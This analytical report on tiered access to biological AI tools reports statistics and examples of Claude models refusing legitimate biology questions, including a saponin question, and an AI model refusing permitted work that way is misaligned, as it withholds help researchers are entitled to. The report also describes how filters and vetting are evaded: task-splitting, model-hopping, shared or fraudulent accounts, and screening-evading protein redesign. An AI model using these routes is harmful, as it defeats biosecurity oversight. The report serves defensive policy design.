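A provider that grants access in steps has to decide which capabilities belong in each tier and what a user must show to reach them. Researchers have published several designs for biology, which describe how to admit users in much more detail than how to remove them.

### The NTI framework

Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts. The framework sorts specialised tools into four risk levels by how much each could help someone cause harm. A tool may belong at a higher level if its developers used new experimental data, if it can design molecules unlike any in nature, or if it works across many organisms.

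| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may use it through an API | Who may have the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | General model of protein or DNA sequences, not validated in a laboratory | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3 (medium) | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users | The same, with a reason to use the tool |
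| 4 (high) | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | The same, with a specific project that needs it |

A user counts as identifiable and legitimate after passing an automated email or phone check and showing a plausible link to a relevant institution or group. If access requires a reason, the user also gives stronger proof of identity, on a video call or with a government document, and shows that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer checks grant papers or institutional support, or contacts a colleague of the user who knows the plans.

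Above level 1, an API user needs one step less vetting than someone who downloads the full model, because the host can monitor requests and keep its safeguards in place. Suppose a researcher at a public institute is developing an influenza vaccine. To use a level 4 model of viral genomes through an API, she might show her passport and publications. To download it, she would also have to show her grant or name a colleague who can confirm the project. Closing her account after the download would not remove her copy of the model.

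None of these checks covers a scientist's behavior at a lower level. If she has a suitable project, she can go straight to a level 4 tool, so the framework is tiered but not incremental. It limits access by need, which can help even when nothing can be learned about users from a lower tier.

The checks are also lighter than those for ordering dangerous DNA. Carter and Butchello note that DNA companies often ask for signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer before filling a high-risk order, which goes beyond even level 4. Carter and Butchello treat software more leniently because it supplies no physical material. A design is further from causing harm than a sample, but police can't seize it the way they can seize a sample.

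Developers currently have little help in choosing an access level. Several organisations in Carter and Butchello's case studies judged the risks of their own tools case by case. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from the engineering biology consortium EBRC, argues that developers need more clarity before they can manage access effectively.

Carter and Butchello suggest that hosts look for unusual numbers or patterns of requests, verify heavy users again, and follow up on warnings or block the output. A host can close an API account, but Carter and Butchello do not set out a procedure for withdrawing access, so the host would have to work out who decides, on what evidence, and whom to tell. For downloaded models at levels 3 and 4, they propose licences that forbid further sharing.

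### Vouching for scientists and sharing sensitive methods

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) adapts the "know your customer" checks that banks use against money laundering. A researcher applies through their institution, which confirms their identity and purpose and takes responsibility for them. The provider screens the model's outputs for similarity to known hazards and monitors the researcher's activity over time. The paper calls these three safeguards tiers, but they aren't levels of access, because every user goes through all of them.

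The vaccine researcher would often trigger the screening because parts of a vaccine resemble parts of a virus. The provider could hold a flagged sequence while a reviewer compares it with her declared purpose, then release it.

Revocation is the main penalty in this proposal, and it requires human review. A provider could also cut off an institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse the tools. Providers would share a list of banned users, so that no one could get around a ban by switching providers. Feldman and colleagues leave review deadlines and appeals to each provider. This is a serious gap, because one mistaken entry on the list could lead every provider to refuse a scientist.

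One scheme already in use controls access to files instead of a hosted model. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published a study in *Science* on AI tools that redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA companies' screening misses them. The full data and code could help someone evade screening this way. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers spent ten months working confidentially with partners to study and fix the weaknesses, and delayed publication until the fixes were in wide use. They then gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, with an endowment to fund its management permanently.

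Scientists who want the material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS divides the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to critical software. Approved users sign agreements that forbid them to disclose the material.

| Scheme | What the user receives | What it provides for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
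| NTI framework | Use through an API, or the full model | No procedure, though monitoring can lead to follow-up or blocked outputs |
| Know-your-customer proposal | Hosted use | Revocation for a person or institution after human review, and a shared exclusion list |
| IBBIS scheme | Data and code | No procedure in Microsoft's description, though individual agreements may contain one |

IBBIS could refuse to send more files to someone it no longer trusted, but it would have to rely on the non-disclosure terms for files it had already sent. The scheme does let IBBIS loosen restrictions by declassifying material when the risk subsides.

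### Researchers without a well-known institution

An email address from a famous university is easy to check, and Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour established, wealthy institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Some scientists may also hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

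Vouching could make this worse. Feldman and colleagues allow institutions to sponsor independent researchers, but any misuse would count against the sponsor. A university may therefore turn away an outsider simply because it would gain little and risk a lot. Feldman and colleagues would treat that refusal as a further sign of risk, so a researcher with no connections could look more dangerous than one with a friend at a university who is willing to help.

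Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* describes the problem on a worldwide scale. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is designing an AI platform for researchers, health officials and manufacturers in many countries, and plans to verify people more strictly for riskier data and tools. Participants at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi said decisions about whom to trust should account for local circumstances, under representative and transparent governance. CEPI also wants clear, objective criteria set in advance. These aims can conflict, because a fixed list of acceptable documents is easy to apply consistently but will exclude some legitimate laboratories that work differently.

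If the vaccine researcher worked at a new laboratory without a biosafety committee, an established institute could supervise her use, or a reviewer could speak to her and to a local health ministry. Both take longer than checking an email address. With a hosted tool, she also needs neither expensive computers nor the expertise to run a model herself, but the host bears the cost. Carter and Butchello call for funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly, since many academic laboratories could not pay for it or keep staff to check applications.

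### What filters let through and what they block

The two toxin cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report show how far a project can get when a provider relies on filters. Anthropic's classifier, built to keep novices away from known weapons, let most of the work through. The venom atlas was part of a state-supported programme. Its stated aim was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas included starting points for molecules that paralyse as well as for ones that relieve pain. Some were related to toxins that are export-controlled because they can incapacitate people.

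The researcher who redesigned toxins was working for a national research programme. The work included part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus that the World Health Organization lists as a priority threat. The researcher wanted to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague, which might conceal a weapon or simply protect an unpublished idea.

Anthropic argues that no classifier can reliably tell what an expert intends when a new molecule could become either a medicine or a poison. It therefore considers the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities to be through trusted user programmes, combined with filters for the most dangerous content and enough data retention to identify misuse.

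The two cases support the criticism of filters better than they support the remedy. Both researchers worked on state programmes, so they could probably have produced the grant papers and institutional backing that Carter and Butchello would require at level 4. A scientist doing the same work in a country where Anthropic offers Claude might well pass the vetting.

Vetting may also miss scientists who do not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research. They could have described their projects honestly, and their institution would have vouched for them.

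Anthropic has a commercial interest in its conclusion, since it already runs such a programme and a small developer would find it harder to run one. Feldman and colleagues, who work at universities, also argue for judging both users and outputs, because current methods cannot reliably predict whether a new protein is dangerous.

Filters can also block harmless work. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tested four models on a benchmark of legitimate biology questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. On a different set of questions, Claude Opus refused those with potential for misuse 55 percentage points more often than similar harmless ones, so its refusals were not random. Benchmark questions may differ from what scientists ask in daily work, and Anthropic has released newer models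 since.

Newer models still refuse some ordinary questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick on bede.im, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds to answer a question about saponin, a soap-like compound that helps remove human DNA from patient samples. Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered it. Quick, a molecular biologist, gave the two best open-weight answers 85% and the Opus 5 answer 75%. One question scored by one grader is weak evidence of which model is better, but the example shows how easily a researcher can get an answer from another model.

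OpenAI also acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. If the lowest tier refuses routine biology, nearly every biologist has a good reason to apply for a higher one, and the provider can no longer learn anything about a user from a request for more access.

### Access limited to a project

Under a project limit, the provider gives access only to what an approved project needs, and only for the duration of that need. The vaccine researcher's approval might cover influenza surface proteins for 12 months. If she asks about another dangerous virus, the ordinary public filters apply.

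A thief who steals a researcher's key can use only the capabilities her project has been given, and only until the provider blocks the key. Suppose a broad credential would open 50 restricted capabilities, but her project needs four. If the thief wants one capability and is equally likely to want any of the 50, her key has an 8% chance of opening it. This limit helps even if nobody notices the theft. It helps less when the thief picks a victim with a suitable project, and it does little against an approved researcher whose own project conceals a harmful aim.

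Shared logins weaken the limit, because the provider has vetted one person but serves several people. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude within ten days, while those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. Moonshot used fraudulent accounts for this, but someone with a vetted account could pass on other people's questions the same way.

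When users have to declare a project, the provider can spot some sharing of access more easily. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a user who is supposed to be analysing mitochondrial genomes but generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. If the vaccine researcher shared access with a colleague who also works on influenza, the colleague's use would not stand out. The provider can make casual sharing harder by giving each person a separate login tied to a hardware key, but colleagues can still submit questions for one another.

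### Capabilities opened by stage

A provider can divide a project into stages and review the user's progress before opening each new one. For the vaccine researcher, this might work as follows:

| Stage | What the provider opens | What she shows first | What she keeps if access ends during this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing strains | Literature review and data analysis | Her affiliation | Notes and analyses |
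| Designing candidates | Design tools for the approved proteins | Her identity and project plan | The above, plus some or all of the designs |
| Testing candidates | Help with failed experiments | Biosafety approval and early results | The above, plus corrections to her methods |
| Preparing production | Detailed help with growing the vaccine virus | Successful tests and approval of the facility | Nearly everything she needs |

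If the provider takes three weeks to notice misuse during the design stage, the user gets up to three weeks of design help but no restricted help with testing or production. Slow revocation therefore does less harm, provided that the most hazardous help comes late in the project. If a design is dangerous on its own, restricting help with later stages offers no protection.

Research also moves back and forth between stages. When a candidate fails in the laboratory, the researcher has to go back to the design tools, so the provider must keep earlier stages open or make her apply again. By the end, she may have almost as much access as a broad credential would have given her. The reviews depend partly on results that users supply, which a dishonest user could invent. Someone who tires of waiting can also use another model for the later stages.

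To sort capabilities into stages, providers need some agreement on which questions are dangerous. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides 542 test questions, written with 15 specialists, into three sets. It proposes that every model answer the 144 questions about ordinary biology and harmless topics that border on dangerous ones. Verified scientists could also get answers to 149 questions about dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses. The remaining 249 concern matters that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how to evade DNA screening. Only specially vetted biosecurity experts who test the safeguards would get answers to these.

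The vaccine researcher could therefore reach the final stage of her project without getting answers to the most dangerous questions. Withholding those answers from all ordinary users also means nobody has to judge whether she is trustworthy enough to have them.

### Cumulative limits

Stages determine what kinds of help a user can get, but a user may still collect a great deal within one stage. A cumulative limit caps the total. Statisticians use such limits when they answer questions about confidential data, because many answers that each reveal almost nothing about a person can together identify that person.

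Differential privacy measures this loss. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. A method $M$ for answering a question has a privacy loss of at most $\varepsilon$ if, for every set $S$ of possible answers,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the answer is about equally likely whether or not the data include that person's record, so it reveals little about them. In the simplest accounting, the losses from successive answers add up. The organisation holding the data can set a total budget and stop answering when the analyst has used it up.

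*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) considers analysts who see earlier answers before deciding what to ask next and how much of the privacy budget to use on it. A privacy filter stops the analysis before the privacy loss exceeds a fixed budget. A privacy odometer keeps a running upper estimate of the loss.

An analyst who has used up a privacy budget cannot restore it by waiting, because they still have the answers. Limits on AI models usually renew each day or month, so they slow users down, but a patient user can eventually collect everything. A cumulative limit on hazardous knowledge would have to work like a privacy budget, and a user who lost access and later regained it would start with whatever allowance they had left.

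Suppose a provider could score the hazard of each answer. Let $B$ be the limit, $b$ the amount the user has already spent, $r$ the amount they spend each day once they turn malicious, and $L$ the revocation latency in days. Before revocation takes effect, they can obtain at most

$$\min(B-b,\; rL)$$

A user who has used 40 points of a 100-point limit and now uses 20 a day will reach the limit in three days. If revocation takes ten days, they can use only 60 more points in that time, instead of 200. The cap works even if nobody suspects the user, as long as the scores reflect what the user obtains.

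There is no agreed unit for hazardous knowledge. The guarantee defined by $\varepsilon$ provably holds whatever else the analyst knows, but the hazard of an answer depends on what the user already has. Ten versions of the same harmless explanation may score ten points even though the last nine add nothing. Two answers that each score one point may be useless separately but complete a procedure together. A provider could give the last missing part a high score only if it knew that the user had the others.

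Users can exploit this weakness by splitting hazardous work into harmless-looking parts, as the Yemen-based weapons group did. Marshall and colleagues warn that users can also spread questions across several models and take advantage of differences in what each refuses. They propose common boundaries for all providers, which would close some of these gaps. A shared record of each person's use would close more, but researchers would have to let competing companies see how they use AI, and the companies would need a common unit for measuring that use, which nobody has.

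If ten members of a laboratory each have their own limit, together they could collect ten times as much as one person. A single limit for the whole project would prevent that, but in a large project, one careless colleague could use up the shared allowance just before a vaccine researcher needed it for production. The provider could then review the project and raise its limit, while keeping the record of what it had already received.

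A provider might do better to count particular capabilities than to add up points. For example, it could let the vaccine researcher get designs for three proteins and require a review before a fourth. Such a rule is crude, but she can understand it in advance and a reviewer can check it.

### Checking outputs before release

Organisations that let researchers work with confidential data often check five things: the project, the people, the data, the place of work and the outputs. A model provider could check outputs by running the model in a trusted research environment and holding each file until someone approves it.

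A hold gives the provider time to detect misuse before the user receives the result. If a provider holds every output for $h$ days and cancels pending exports when it revokes access, a user keeps the outputs from only the first $\max(0,\,L-h)$ days of misuse, where $L$ is the revocation latency in days. With a two-day hold and a latency of ten days, the user keeps the outputs from the first eight days. If the latency is only one day, the user keeps none.

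This works only if the user cannot read the output while it is on hold. If the vaccine researcher can see a design on her screen, she can photograph it or remember part of it. To prevent this, a provider would have to hide the result until the check is done, which would make the back-and-forth of research very slow.

One US national laboratory in Carter and Butchello's case studies goes further. Only federal agencies may use its detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States. An agency asks about a scenario, and the laboratory's staff run the model and explain the results in briefings. If the laboratory stopped serving an agency, it would have no copies of the model to recover, but the agency would keep the briefings. The model needs so much computing power that the laboratory can answer only a limited number of requests. The staff have also struggled to publish their work,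 because few journals accept results from a model that others cannot examine.

Checking every output by hand would be very expensive for a popular scientific model. If 1,000 researchers each exported five files a day and each check took ten minutes, the provider would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. If automated screening cleared 98% of the files, two or three people could check the rest. The screening would then decide most cases, but as Feldman and colleagues describe, comparing a sequence with known hazards does not catch a dangerous design that resembles none of them.

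The vaccine researcher eventually needs her design to make the protein. The provider could send an approved sequence directly to a DNA company so that she never receives the file, but once the DNA arrived, she could read its sequence with ordinary laboratory equipment.

### Fast revocation compared with incremental access

A provider could instead give the vaccine researcher a broad credential and concentrate on revoking it quickly. The table compares this approach to an incremental system with project limits, stages and a cumulative limit.

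| | Broad credential with fast revocation | Incremental access |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive output | Prevents it only if the provider acts before the request | Prevents it if the user never reaches the tier that contains it |
| Steady collection | Loses more with every day before revocation | Loses no more than the tier or limit allows |
| Stolen key | Thief can use every capability until the provider blocks the key | Thief can use only what the victim's project opens |
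| Burden on honest users | One application, then few interruptions | Repeated reviews for those who need higher tiers |
| Dependence on detection | Almost complete | Lower, but the provider must classify hazards correctly |

The user in the earlier example needs 30 days to collect everything they want at a steady rate. If ten days pass between the first misuse and the last provider's refusal, a broad credential lets them keep one-third of it. If nine of those days are spent on detection and investigation, even instant propagation only reduces this to 30%. A cumulative limit of one-fifth of the total would stop the same user after six days, even if nobody had noticed the misuse. Revocation would beat this limit only if the whole process took less than six days. A provider can use both, in which case the user keeps the smaller amount.

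Incremental access can take less work than granting broad credentials. Suppose that vetting a researcher for a broad credential takes two hours, because it has to justify access to everything. In a tiered system, a basic check takes half an hour, and the reviews for the top tier take another six hours. For 10,000 researchers, broad credentials would take 20,000 hours. The tiered system would take 11,000 hours if 10% of the researchers need the top tier, 20,000 if a quarter do, and 35,000 if half do. These times are assumptions, but they show why a low tier that supports ordinary research keeps the workload manageable.

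Most people in this example spend less time on tiered access than they would on a broad credential, but those doing the most sensitive work, including many vaccine researchers, spend three times as much. But a mistake has smaller effects under tiered access. If the provider wrongly stops the vaccine researcher from entering the production stage, she can continue testing, whereas wrongly revoking a broad credential would cut off all her restricted work.

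Incremental access depends more on judging capabilities correctly in advance than on catching misuse. The toxin cases show how that judgment can go wrong, since Anthropic's classifier screened for known weapons while the researchers designed new molecules. If a provider puts a dangerous capability in a low tier by mistake, lightly vetted users can take what they need from it. Moving the capability to a higher tier later is no better than revoking access late.

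Emergencies need separate arrangements. CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat, and a month of reviews would use almost a third of that time. A provider could vet response teams and let them practise with the tools before an outbreak, then open the higher tiers to them when health authorities declare an emergency. If this access had an end date, the teams would return to their usual tiers without anyone having to revoke it.
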